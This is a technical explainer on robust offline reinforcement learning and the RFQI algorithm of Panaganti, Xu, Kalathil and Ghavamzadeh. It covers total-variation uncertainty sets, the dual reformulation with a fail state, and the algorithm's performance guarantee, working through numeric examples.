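# Dileep Kalathil on robust offline reinforcement learning and the RFQI algorithm

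## The problem of learning from fixed data for an environment that may change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In robust offline reinforcement learning, the program has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, and what it learns has to keep working if the environment later behaves differently from the one recorded. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) introduced an algorithm for this problem, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI). Kishan Panaganti and Zaiyan Xu, both then at Texas A&M University, wrote the paper with Dileep Kalathil, also of Texas A&M, and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Google Research.

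Engineers might run a walking robot in a simulator for a million time steps and log every posture, motor command and result. A program then learns from the log which command to give in each posture. If the joints swing freely in the simulator but are stiff on the physical robot, a push that used to bring the leg forward in time will leave it short, and the robot will stumble into postures that rarely appear in the log. Panaganti and colleagues tested a version of this case on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose leg joint has a default stiffness of zero. They raised the stiffness step by step to 60 and measured how much reward the robot still collected.

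Panaganti and colleagues motivate their work by noting that reinforcement learning needs many samples, so training directly on a real system is expensive and can be dangerous. Engineers instead train on simulators or historical logs, then deploy the result as if the simulator or log described the real system faithfully. The paper lists modelling errors, parameters that drift over time and adversarial disturbances as reasons why it often does not. For a mobile robot, the friction, mass, sensor noise, action delay, terrain, weather or lighting may differ from those in training. They write that policies "can fail dramatically when faced with even mild changes". The difference between a simulator's dynamics and those of the physical system is known as the sim-to-real gap.

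### Values, policies and fitted Q-iteration

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state $s$ (for the robot, the angles and speeds of its joints). The program chooses an action $a$ (the motor commands) and receives a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The system then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_{s,a}(s')$. Together, these probabilities make up the transition model $P$. Joint stiffness, friction and mass enter the description only through $P$, so a robot with stiffer joints has the same states, actions and rewards but a different transition model.

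A policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a stream of rewards, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a constant between 0 and 1, supplies it: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The Q-function gives the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

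$$Q_{\pi,P}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

If rewards are at most 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The RFQI experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, so values are at most 100, and a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Anyone who knows the Q-function of the best policy can recover that policy by picking the highest-valued action in each state.

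Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset of $N$ recorded transitions. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)$. The program cannot try an action to see what happens, so it depends on what the recording policy did.

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, approximated a Q-function from records of exactly this form. An earlier paper had already described the algorithm, but Ernst and colleagues gave it the name fitted Q-iteration (FQI). It starts from a function $f_0$ that is zero everywhere and repeats one regression:

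$$f_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_b f_k(s'_i,b)-f(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of candidate functions for the regression, for instance all neural networks of a given shape. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the recorded next state, according to the current estimate. The first round therefore fits only immediate rewards, the second fits rewards over two steps, and each later round adds one more step.

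Every $s'_i$ in that formula comes from the environment that produced the data. FQI therefore estimates how good an action is in that environment, and the regression doesn't account for the fact that the same action might lead to a different next state in another.

### The robust Markov decision process

Operations researchers had studied the planning side of this problem since at least 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2005) modelled this ambiguity by assigning each state-action pair a set of possible next-state distributions. The resulting model is the robust Markov decision process, the framework RFQI uses.

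Its centre is the nominal model $P^\circ$, the transition probabilities of the environment that generated the data. Around it lies the uncertainty set, which contains all transition models within a chosen distance of $P^\circ$. Panaganti and colleagues build it separately for each pair:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\big\{P_{s,a}:\ \tfrac12\lVert P_{s,a}-P^\circ_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\rho\big\}.$$

The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The radius $\rho$ sets the size of the set, and a larger $\rho$ requires more robustness.

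Suppose a step leaves the robot upright with probability 0.95 and fallen with probability 0.05. With $\rho=0.1$, the set contains every distribution that shifts at most 0.1 of the probability elsewhere, so in the worst model the robot falls with probability 0.15. If being upright is worth 80 and being fallen is worth 0, the expected value of the next state drops from 76 to 68.

Because each state-action pair has its own set, the worst model can combine the most harmful distributions for every pair independently. Iyengar calls this property "rectangularity". It makes the problem solvable one step at a time, but the policy may guard against physically impossible models. For example, a stiff joint changes all of a robot's movements in a coordinated way, but the set also includes models in which each movement goes wrong in its own worst way.

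The objective is a max-min. A policy's robust value is its value under the worst model in the set, and the optimal robust policy has the highest robust value:

$$V^*=\sup_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_{\pi,P},$$

where $V_{\pi,P}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ and model $P$. The step-by-step counterpart is the robust Bellman operator, which sets a state-action value to its reward plus the discounted next-state value under the worst model:

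$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_b Q(s',b).$$

Here $p$ ranges over the next-state distributions in the set for that pair. In the example, with a reward of 1 for the step, the ordinary update gives $1+0.99\times76\approx76.2$ and the robust one $1+0.99\times68\approx68.3$. Applying $T$ to two different Q-functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore converges to a single function $Q^*$, which gives the optimal robust policy as before. This procedure works when the uncertainty set is known and there are few enough states to list.

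Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that learning a robust policy can be worth the extra effort. They constructed a decision process with two possible models in which the best policy for the nominal model has a worst-case value lower than the robust policy's by a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$. The values of any two policies can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so up to a constant the nominal model's best policy does as badly as an arbitrary one. The theorem shows that such a process exists, but how often real tasks resemble it is an empirical question.

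The word "robust" has other meanings in reinforcement learning. In corruption-robust offline learning, an adversary has tampered with a fraction of the records, and the goal is to find the best policy for the original environment. In work on noisy observations, the environment is also unchanged, but the policy receives a distorted reading of the state. RFQI assumes that the records and state readings are accurate, and guards against changes in the dynamics. These changes can include noise in the actions. If a faulty motor replaces the chosen action with a random one with probability $p$, the effective transition model differs from the nominal one by at most $p$ in total variation.

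### Kalathil's other work on robustness

Two earlier papers by Panaganti and Kalathil each solved part of the problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020) addresses large state spaces. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the robust value of the current policy and improving the policy, and it represents values as weighted sums of fixed features. On the small control tasks CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, it held up better than non-robust methods under changed parameters.

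It learned online, though, from fresh interaction with a simulator, and it could not use nonlinear functions such as neural networks. Its main theorem bounds the error in the limit of infinitely many iterations but does not establish how many samples a user needs. The proof also requires a constant $\beta$ that is at least as large as the discount factor, and $\beta$ must stay below one half even when the algorithm knows the exact shape of the uncertainty set. The guarantee thus covers only discount factors below 0.5, at which a reward two steps ahead counts for less than a quarter of an immediate one. The authors report that the algorithm still converged in their tests when the condition failed. They named nonlinear approximation, sample counts and offline data as future work.

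The 2021 paper supplied the sample counts. Its algorithm, robust empirical value iteration, estimates the nominal model from samples and then applies the robust Bellman operator to the estimate. For total variation sets it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum from a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The best result for ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller by a factor of $|\mathcal{S}|/(1-\gamma)$, and Panaganti and Kalathil left open whether robustness really costs that much or their proof technique does. Kalathil returned to such counts with Panaganti and Xu in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and the subject is still active, as *Improved Sample Complexity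 of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) attests.

The 2021 algorithm could not learn from recorded data. It needs a "generative model", here meaning a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state-action pair on request, and it draws the same number of samples for every pair. It is also tabular, which means it stores a separate value for each state. That is feasible for its two test problems, a betting game with 99 states and an 8-by-8 grid, but not for a robot with continuous joint angles. RFQI instead learns from a dataset with whatever mix of states and actions was recorded, and it represents values with general function classes. Panaganti and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had done this with a performance guarantee.

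Kalathil has since applied worst-case training to language models. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model directly on human choices between pairs of answers. Because the people who use a model may have different preferences from the people who supplied the choices, the robust method minimizes the worst expected loss over an uncertainty set around the distribution of the preference data. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one robust variant raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 0.62 to 0.75 and on a mathematics benchmark from 0.03 to 0.22, while a multistep-reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The proven error bound also shrinks more slowly than that of ordinary DPO, with the fourth root of the number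 of samples rather than the square root.

### Three difficulties

Panaganti and colleagues give three reasons why replacing the ordinary update in FQI with the robust Bellman operator is not a small change.

*The data come from only one model.* The robust value depends on every model in the uncertainty set, and nobody can collect data from all of them. The log of the loose-jointed simulator, for example, contains no steps taken with stiff joints. Importance sampling, a standard remedy, reweights the recorded transitions to match another model, but its estimates often have high variance. It also cannot produce a next state that never occurs under the nominal model, and a total variation set includes models that lead to such states.

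The operator requires a separate worst-case search for each state-action pair, which takes a lot of computation even when the set of models is known. Here the set is unknown, because the learner sees only samples from $P^\circ$. Sampling causes a further problem. In ordinary FQI, a single recorded next state gives a target that is correct on average. This does not work for the robust operator, because a minimum over a set of distributions is not an average of that kind. Panaganti and Kalathil had already encountered this problem in the tabular case, where the worst case around an estimated model differs, on average, from the worst case around the true one.

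FQI approximates only the Q-function. A robust version must also approximate the solution of the worst-case search, and that solution is part of the regression target. An error in the search therefore shifts the target, the regression adds its own error when fitting it, and the next round's search starts from the result. RFQI avoids searching over models by using a dual reformulation, which needs averages under the nominal model alone, but it must still control both errors from one round to the next.

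## How RFQI turns one dataset into a worst-case update

RFQI keeps the regression loop of FQI and changes only the target, which has to reflect the worst model in the uncertainty set.

### From a search over models to a search for one number

Write $V(s')=\max_b Q(s',b)$ for the value of a next state. The robust Bellman operator needs the lowest mean of $V$ that any distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ can produce. Panaganti and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the solution of a problem with a single unknown number, $\eta$:

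$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-\rho\big(\eta-\min_{s''}V(s'')\big)_+\Big\}.$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the dual reformulation. Its only average is under $P^\circ$, so recorded next states can estimate it. It is also concave in $\eta$, which means that any local maximum is the global one. (The paper reverses the signs and writes a convex minimization.)

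Panaganti and colleagues derive the formula from a general duality theorem, but it also follows from an elementary argument. If every next-state value is capped at some level $\eta$, the capped values have a nominal mean of $\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-V)_+]$ and lie between the lowest value of any state and $\eta$. Moving at most $\rho$ of the probability can therefore lower their mean by at most $\rho$ times the width of that range. Capping never raises a value, so subtracting this maximum drop from the nominal mean gives a lower bound on the mean of the original values under every model in the set. The worst model moves $\rho$ of the probability from the highest-valued states to the lowest-valued one, and the bound is exact when $\eta$ is the lowest value from which that model removes probability.

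### The fail state

The last term of the formula contains the lowest value over all states, including states that the nominal model never reaches from this pair. A tabular algorithm can look up this minimum, but finding it is a hard search problem with continuous joint angles and a neural network. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which uses the same dual, describes the task as generally intractable.

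Panaganti and colleagues remove the term by assumption. They suppose that the system has a fail state $s_f$, which gives zero reward and which the agent can never leave under any model in the set. Rewards are never negative, so no state can be worth less than $s_f$, and the lowest value is 0. RFQI starts from a Q-function of zero everywhere, and exact updates keep it at zero in the fail state. For a function $f$ with that property, and with $V(s')=\max_b f(s',b)$, the robust update becomes

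$$(Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\min_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-(1-\rho)\eta\Big\}.$$

Suppose an action leads to next states worth 10, 6 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\rho=0.2$. The nominal mean is $5+1.8+0.4=7.2$. The worst model moves 0.2 of the probability from the best outcome to the fail state, so the mean falls to $0.3\times10+0.3\times6+0.2\times2=5.2$.

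The dual gives the same number without using any other model. At $\eta=10$, the average shortfall below $\eta$ is $0.3\times4+0.2\times8=2.8$, so the dual objective is $0.8\times10-2.8=5.2$. Other values of $\eta$ give smaller results, such as 4.0 at $\eta=6$ and 4.8 at $\eta=12$.

In this example, the moved probability goes to a state that the nominal model never reaches from this state-action pair. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier proofs, including the one for RFQI, define total variation in a way that implicitly excludes such moves. Under that definition, the worst case could only move the 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 2, for a mean of 5.6. Lu and colleagues prove the same dual formula for the broader definition, so the fail-state version and its mean of 5.2 remain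 valid.

### One function in place of many searches

The update still requires a separate $\eta$ for every state-action pair. A robot's log of a million records contains close to a million different pairs, most with a single recorded next state, so there is too little time and data to solve for each $\eta$ separately.

RFQI instead learns one function $g(s,a)$, the dual variable function, whose output serves as $\eta$ for any pair. It minimizes the loss

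$$L(g;f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu,\ s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\Big[\big(g(s,a)-V(s')\big)_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the recorded state-action pairs. Panaganti and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss equals the average of the separate minima. An unrestricted $g$ can take any value at one pair without changing its value at another, so the best $g$ simply consists of the best $\eta$ at each pair.

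In practice, RFQI replaces the expectation with an average over the dataset, which is known as empirical risk minimization, and picks $g$ from a class $\mathcal{G}$, such as small neural networks. Restricting $g$ to this class introduces an error, but it also lets records from similar situations determine $g$ jointly. The correct $\eta$ maximizes the dual expression, so a fixed but imperfect $g$ can only lower the expected target, which makes the update more cautious.

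### The loop

The last step is a least-squares regression on the modified target. The whole algorithm reads:

```
Input: records (s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i), radius ρ, discount γ, rounds K
Q ← 0 everywhere
Repeat K times:
    v_i ← highest value of Q(s'_i, b) over all actions b

    Step 1. Fit the dual variable function.
    g ← function in G with the lowest average of
        max(g(s_i, a_i) − v_i, 0) − (1 − ρ) · g(s_i, a_i)

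    Step 2. Fit the next Q-function.
    y_i ← r_i − γ · max(g(s_i, a_i) − v_i, 0)
              + γ · (1 − ρ) · g(s_i, a_i)
    Q ← function in F with the lowest average of
        (y_i − Q(s_i, a_i))²

Return the policy that picks the action with the highest Q
```

Step 1 must come first because the target in Step 2 depends on $g$, and it must be repeated every round because the next-state values $v_i$ change with $Q$. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the best $g$ rises to the top of the range of next-state values, and the expected target approaches that of FQI.

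### What the update computes

$g$ learns the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the next-state value. Raising $\eta$ slightly changes the quantity in braces in the update at the rate $P^\circ(V(s')\le\eta)-(1-\rho)$, so the minimum lies where the probability of a next state worth at most $\eta$ reaches $1-\rho$.

Fitting $g$ is thus quantile regression, a standard method for predicting a percentile instead of a mean. The usual quantile regression loss at level $1-\rho$ differs from RFQI's only by the term $(1-\rho)V(s')$, which does not depend on $g$. The function $g$ estimates the 80th percentile (10 in the example) when $\rho=0.2$ and the median when $\rho=0.5$.

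Taking the factor $1-\rho$ out of the dual gives a second result:

$$\max_\eta\big\{(1-\rho)\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-V)_+]\big\}=(1-\rho)\,\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{1-\rho}\mathbb{E}[(\eta-V)_+]\Big\}.$$

The maximum on the right is the lower conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst share of cases. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this formula for it. The robust value of the next state is therefore $1-\rho$ times the mean of the worst $1-\rho$ share of outcomes. In the example, the worst 80% consists of probability 0.2 at 2, 0.3 at 6 and 0.3 at 10. Its mean is 6.5, so the robust value is $0.8\times6.5=5.2$.

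Lu and colleagues prove an equivalent result. When the lowest value is 0, the worst case over the total variation set equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over the set of distributions that give no state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal probability. For $\rho=0.2$ the limit is 1.25 times, so the probabilities of the outcomes worth 2, 6 and 10 become 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and the mean is again 6.5. They also note that the factor $1-\rho$ acts as an additional discount at every step.

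The connection between risk aversion and robustness predates RFQI. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) showed that the CVaR of a total discounted cost equals the expected cost under worst-case changes to the transition probabilities within an error budget. RFQI applies this connection to the next-state value at each step, not to the total reward of an episode. The difference matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a risk measure on the total return corresponds to a set of distributions over whole trajectories, which is not in general a set of transition models.

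### The shorter horizon

If transitions are deterministic, every share of the outcomes has the same mean, because there is only one outcome. The exact robust update then reduces to

$$(Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_b f(s',b),$$

which is ordinary Q-iteration with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. In this case the worst model sends the agent to the fail state with probability $\rho$ at every step, whatever it does. All that remains of the robustness is a preference for early rewards.

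The reduction is large at the settings in the RFQI paper. Panaganti and colleagues found that $\rho=0.5$ worked best on Hopper, which with $\gamma=0.99$ gives a discount factor of 0.495. A reward ten steps ahead then has less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with about 90% at a discount factor of 0.99. The deterministic case is relevant to these experiments because physics simulators such as Hopper's normally compute the next state deterministically from the full state and the action.

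When transitions are random, the update again penalizes bad outcomes, but the horizon stays short. With rewards of at most 1 and a fail state, no robust value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$, which is about 2 at these settings instead of 100. For tasks of fixed length, Lu and colleagues prove a matching bound of $1/\rho$ on the difference between the robust values of any two states.

These results apply to the exact update. A trained network cannot represent every transition separately, so it may treat the differences between similar records as randomness, in which case $g$ estimates a quantile across those records. It is unclear how much of RFQI's measured robustness comes from this effect and how much from the shorter horizon. Running ordinary FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 would help answer this, but the paper lists 0.99 for both algorithms in every environment.

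### Why single recorded samples are enough

A logged dataset in a continuous environment almost never contains the same state-action pair twice. RFQI can work with one next state per pair because, for a fixed $g$, its target is correct on average. With $g=10$ in the example, a record whose next state is worth 10 contributes $0.8\times10-0=8$ to the target before discounting. Records with next states worth 6 and 2 contribute 4 and 0. The regression in Step 2 averages these contributions, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the robust value, $4+1.2+0=5.2$.

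The calculation requires that $g$ does not adapt to individual records. If $\mathcal{G}$ is flexible enough for $g$ to match every recorded next-state value exactly, the contributions become 8, 4.8 and 1.6, with an average of 5.76. This is 0.8 times the nominal mean, so the update still applies the extra discount but no longer gives bad outcomes extra weight.

Other distances between distributions do not allow this approach. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for example, measures the difference between two distributions by the average logarithm of their probability ratio. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use a KL uncertainty set of radius $\delta$, for which the worst-case value is

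$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

This dual also has one unknown number and an average under $P^\circ$ alone, but the logarithm is outside the average. Swapping the order would change the result, so the learner has to estimate the average accurately for each state-action pair before taking the logarithm, which requires many next states from the same pair.

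With a single next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the expression in braces becomes $V(s')-\beta\delta$. Its maximum is $V(s')$, at $\beta=0$. Averaging this over the records in the example gives 7.2, the nominal mean, however large the radius.

Cui and colleagues call this the double-sampling problem. A consistent estimate needs one set of samples for the outer average over pairs and an independent set for the inner average over next states. In a continuous environment, the second set is empty for nearly every pair, so they train a generative model of the transitions and draw additional next states from it. RFQI doesn't need such a model because the total variation dual is linear in the nominal transition probabilities once $g$ is fixed.

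### Where a fail state exists

Panaganti and colleagues consider the fail-state assumption mild and give the example of a robot that collapses and cannot get up. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) adopts the assumption for the same reason. Hopper fits it well because an episode of the standard task ends when the robot's body drops too low or tilts too far, and no reward follows.

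Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner on which Panaganti and colleagues also tested RFQI, may not fit the theory. In its standard task, an episode runs for a fixed number of steps even if the robot lands on its back, and the robot can earn reward again as soon as it moves forward. The reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so it can be negative, which the theory excludes.

For the exact update, a missing fail state distorts the values but not the choice of actions. This too is a derivation. Suppose that the lowest robust value of any state is $m$ instead of 0. The worst model sends $\rho$ of the probability to that state whichever action the agent takes, so the correct update contains an additional $\gamma\rho m$ for every pair. Leaving it out lowers the final Q-function by the same constant everywhere,

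$$\frac{\gamma\rho m}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)},$$

and the highest-valued action in each state remains the same. (If $m$ is negative, the values shift upwards, and $\eta$ must be free to take negative values.)

The assumption's more important effect is on what the data must cover. Lu and colleagues construct a system with a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Under the nominal model, the agent never leaves the good state, so a learner that starts there and can only interact with the nominal environment never sees the bad one. The worst model moves the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$. In the bad state, one of two actions gives a better chance of returning, but the learner has no data to tell which. Lu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the robust policy in this setting.

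If the bad state is a fail state, the missing data do no harm, because no action helps there. Lu and colleagues show that it is enough for the lowest optimal robust value to be 0, even if the agent can leave the state that has it. Half-Cheetah may not meet even this weaker condition. Its worst state may be one from which a good policy recovers, and a log of ordinary running may contain few examples of recovery.

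## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

The existence of a fail state is one of four assumptions behind RFQI's performance guarantee. The others concern the data's coverage and the capacity of the two function classes, $\mathcal{F}$ for Q-functions and $\mathcal{G}$ for dual variable functions. Panaganti and colleagues use these assumptions to bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal robust policy.

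Let $J^\pi$ be the robust value of a policy $\pi$, averaged over the starting states. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal robust policy and $\pi_K$ the policy that RFQI returns after $K$ rounds. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\gamma^K+\sqrt{C}\,\big(\gamma\varepsilon_{dual}+\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}\big)+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,\ell}{N}}\,\Big],$$

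where $\ell=\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)$.

The constant $C$ describes the coverage of the data, while $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_{dual}$ measure the shortcomings of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. The sizes $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the number of functions in each class. For an infinite class, such as all neural networks of a given shape, a covering number replaces the count. This is the number of functions needed to come close to every member of the class.

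$J^\pi$ is a worst-case value, so in every environment in the uncertainty set, $\pi_K$ earns on average at least $J^{\pi^*}$ minus the right-hand side. The theorem also assumes that the $N$ records are independent draws from $\mu$. Consecutive steps of a robot's log are not independent, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

### The three error terms

*Unfinished iteration.* The first term, $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)^2$, bounds the effect of stopping after $K$ rounds. At $\gamma=0.99$ it drops below 1 after 917 rounds.

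The middle term is the approximation error, which neither more data nor more rounds will reduce. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. Even with $C=1$ and a perfect $\mathcal{G}$, this term stays below 1 only if $\mathcal{F}$ matches each robust update with a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.00004, on values that range up to 100.

The last term is the sampling error, which comes from fitting both functions to a finite dataset. It halves when the number of records quadruples.

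### How the proof works

The proof first converts errors in the Q-function into losses for the policy. RFQI picks the action with the highest estimated value, so at any one step it loses at most the estimation error at the best action plus the error at the action it picks. Adding up these losses over the discounted future gives

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert Q^*-Q_K\rVert_{1,\nu},$$

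where the norm is the average absolute error over a distribution $\nu$ of state-action pairs that some policy visits under $P^\circ$. A well-known lemma supplies this step for ordinary FQI. Panaganti and colleagues knew of no robust version and derived the recursion themselves.

The error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the error before it, plus whatever the round adds. RFQI controls the added error only on average over the dataset, and the factor $\sqrt{C}$ converts this into an average over the pairs that a policy visits. Summing over all rounds gives a bound of $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$ plus $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error that a single round can add.

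Part of the added error comes from an imperfect $g$, which can only lower the expected target. The average reduction is exactly $\gamma$ times the amount by which the loss of $g$ exceeds the lowest achievable loss, so RFQI reduces the error in the target by minimizing that loss. A standard result on empirical risk minimization shows that the excess shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ until it reaches $\varepsilon_{dual}$.

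The rest of the error comes from the least-squares regression. The proof bounds it with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities can be from its expectation. This error also shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, down to $\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}$.

The constants in the theorem are slightly too small for this argument because they leave out the factor 2 from the first step and the sampling error of $g$. Including both would raise the sampling term by less than a factor of four in the example below and would not change the rates.

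### The bound in numbers

Suppose a dataset has a million records, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.5$, a logarithm $\ell$ of 100 and $C=1$, the lowest value possible. The sampling error is then

$$\frac{16}{0.5\times0.01^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\times100}{10^6}}\approx1.4\text{ million}.$$

No policy can earn more than 100, so the theorem does not rule out that RFQI has returned the worst possible policy. Reducing the term to 100 would take about $1.8\times10^{14}$ records. A logarithm of 100 is also optimistic for neural networks. For networks with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 220,000.

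The bound is still useful for showing how the error scales. The number of states does not appear in it, which is the main advance over tabular methods. The size of the function classes enters only through the square root of a logarithm, so doubling the number of parameters in both networks raises the sampling error term by about 40%. The horizon matters far more. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 1,000. Because the bound is an upper limit, the actual error may grow more slowly.

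Solving for $N$ gives a sample count of the order of

$$\frac{\ell}{\rho^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Panaganti and colleagues compare RFQI's count with the tabular robust count of $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|/((\rho\varepsilon)^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. The RFQI count is for a gap of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, while Panaganti and Kalathil's tabular count is for a gap of $\varepsilon$. For a gap of $\varepsilon$, RFQI needs $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 10,000 times as many records at $\gamma=0.99$. If this difference in gaps is ignored, RFQI appears to match the tabular result and save a factor of $|\mathcal{S}|$, because the logarithm is of the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ for a table of values.

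The paper also compares its guarantee with one for non-robust offline learning, citing a sample count of $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ from a 2019 analysis by Chen and Jiang. Robustness adds the factor $1/\rho^2$ and the logarithm of $|\mathcal{G}|$.

The factor $1/\rho^2$ is surprising because it sends the bound to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 0, even though RFQI then becomes ordinary FQI. The factor appears to be an artefact of the proof, which lets $g$ take values up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. Once $\eta$ exceeds the highest next-state value, the dual objective only falls, at the rate $\rho$, so the best $\eta$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, with or without a fail state. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains only functions with values up to that limit, the regression targets are also at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and the same argument works without the $1/\rho$. This is an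 inference from the published proof, not a result stated in the paper. Restricting $\mathcal{G}$ in this way would halve the figure of 1.4 million if the other constants stayed the same.

### Coverage of the data

Let $d_{\pi,P^\circ}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair in the nominal environment. Concentrability is the condition that

$$\frac{d_{\pi,P^\circ}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le\sqrt{C}$$

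for every pair and every policy. "Every policy" includes ones that nobody would want to use. Suppose that a state lies at the end of one particular sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. A policy that heads for it always arrives, but random logging gets there about once in a million attempts. $\sqrt{C}$ is then at least about a million, and the required number of records grows with $C$, which is about $10^{12}$.

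Coverage under $P^\circ$ is enough, even though the method guards against other models, because the worst model moves probability only to the fail state, whose value is known. No other next state becomes more likely than it was under $P^\circ$, so an error in its estimated value carries no more weight than it would under $P^\circ$. In the proof, two robust updates therefore differ by at most $\gamma$ times the average, under $P^\circ$, of the difference between their next-state values.

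Later work has tried to replace "every policy" with a single good one. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that RFQI is pessimistic about the environment but not about its data. If a rarely recorded action looks good by chance, nothing in the algorithm corrects the estimate. Their method first builds a confidence region $\widehat{\mathcal{P}}$ of nominal models that are compatible with the data. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

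$$\inf_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal{P}}}\ \inf_{\widetilde P\in\Phi(P)}V_{\pi,\widetilde P},$$

where $\Phi(P)$ is the uncertainty set around $P$. The outer minimum guards against sampling error and the inner one against changes in the dynamics.

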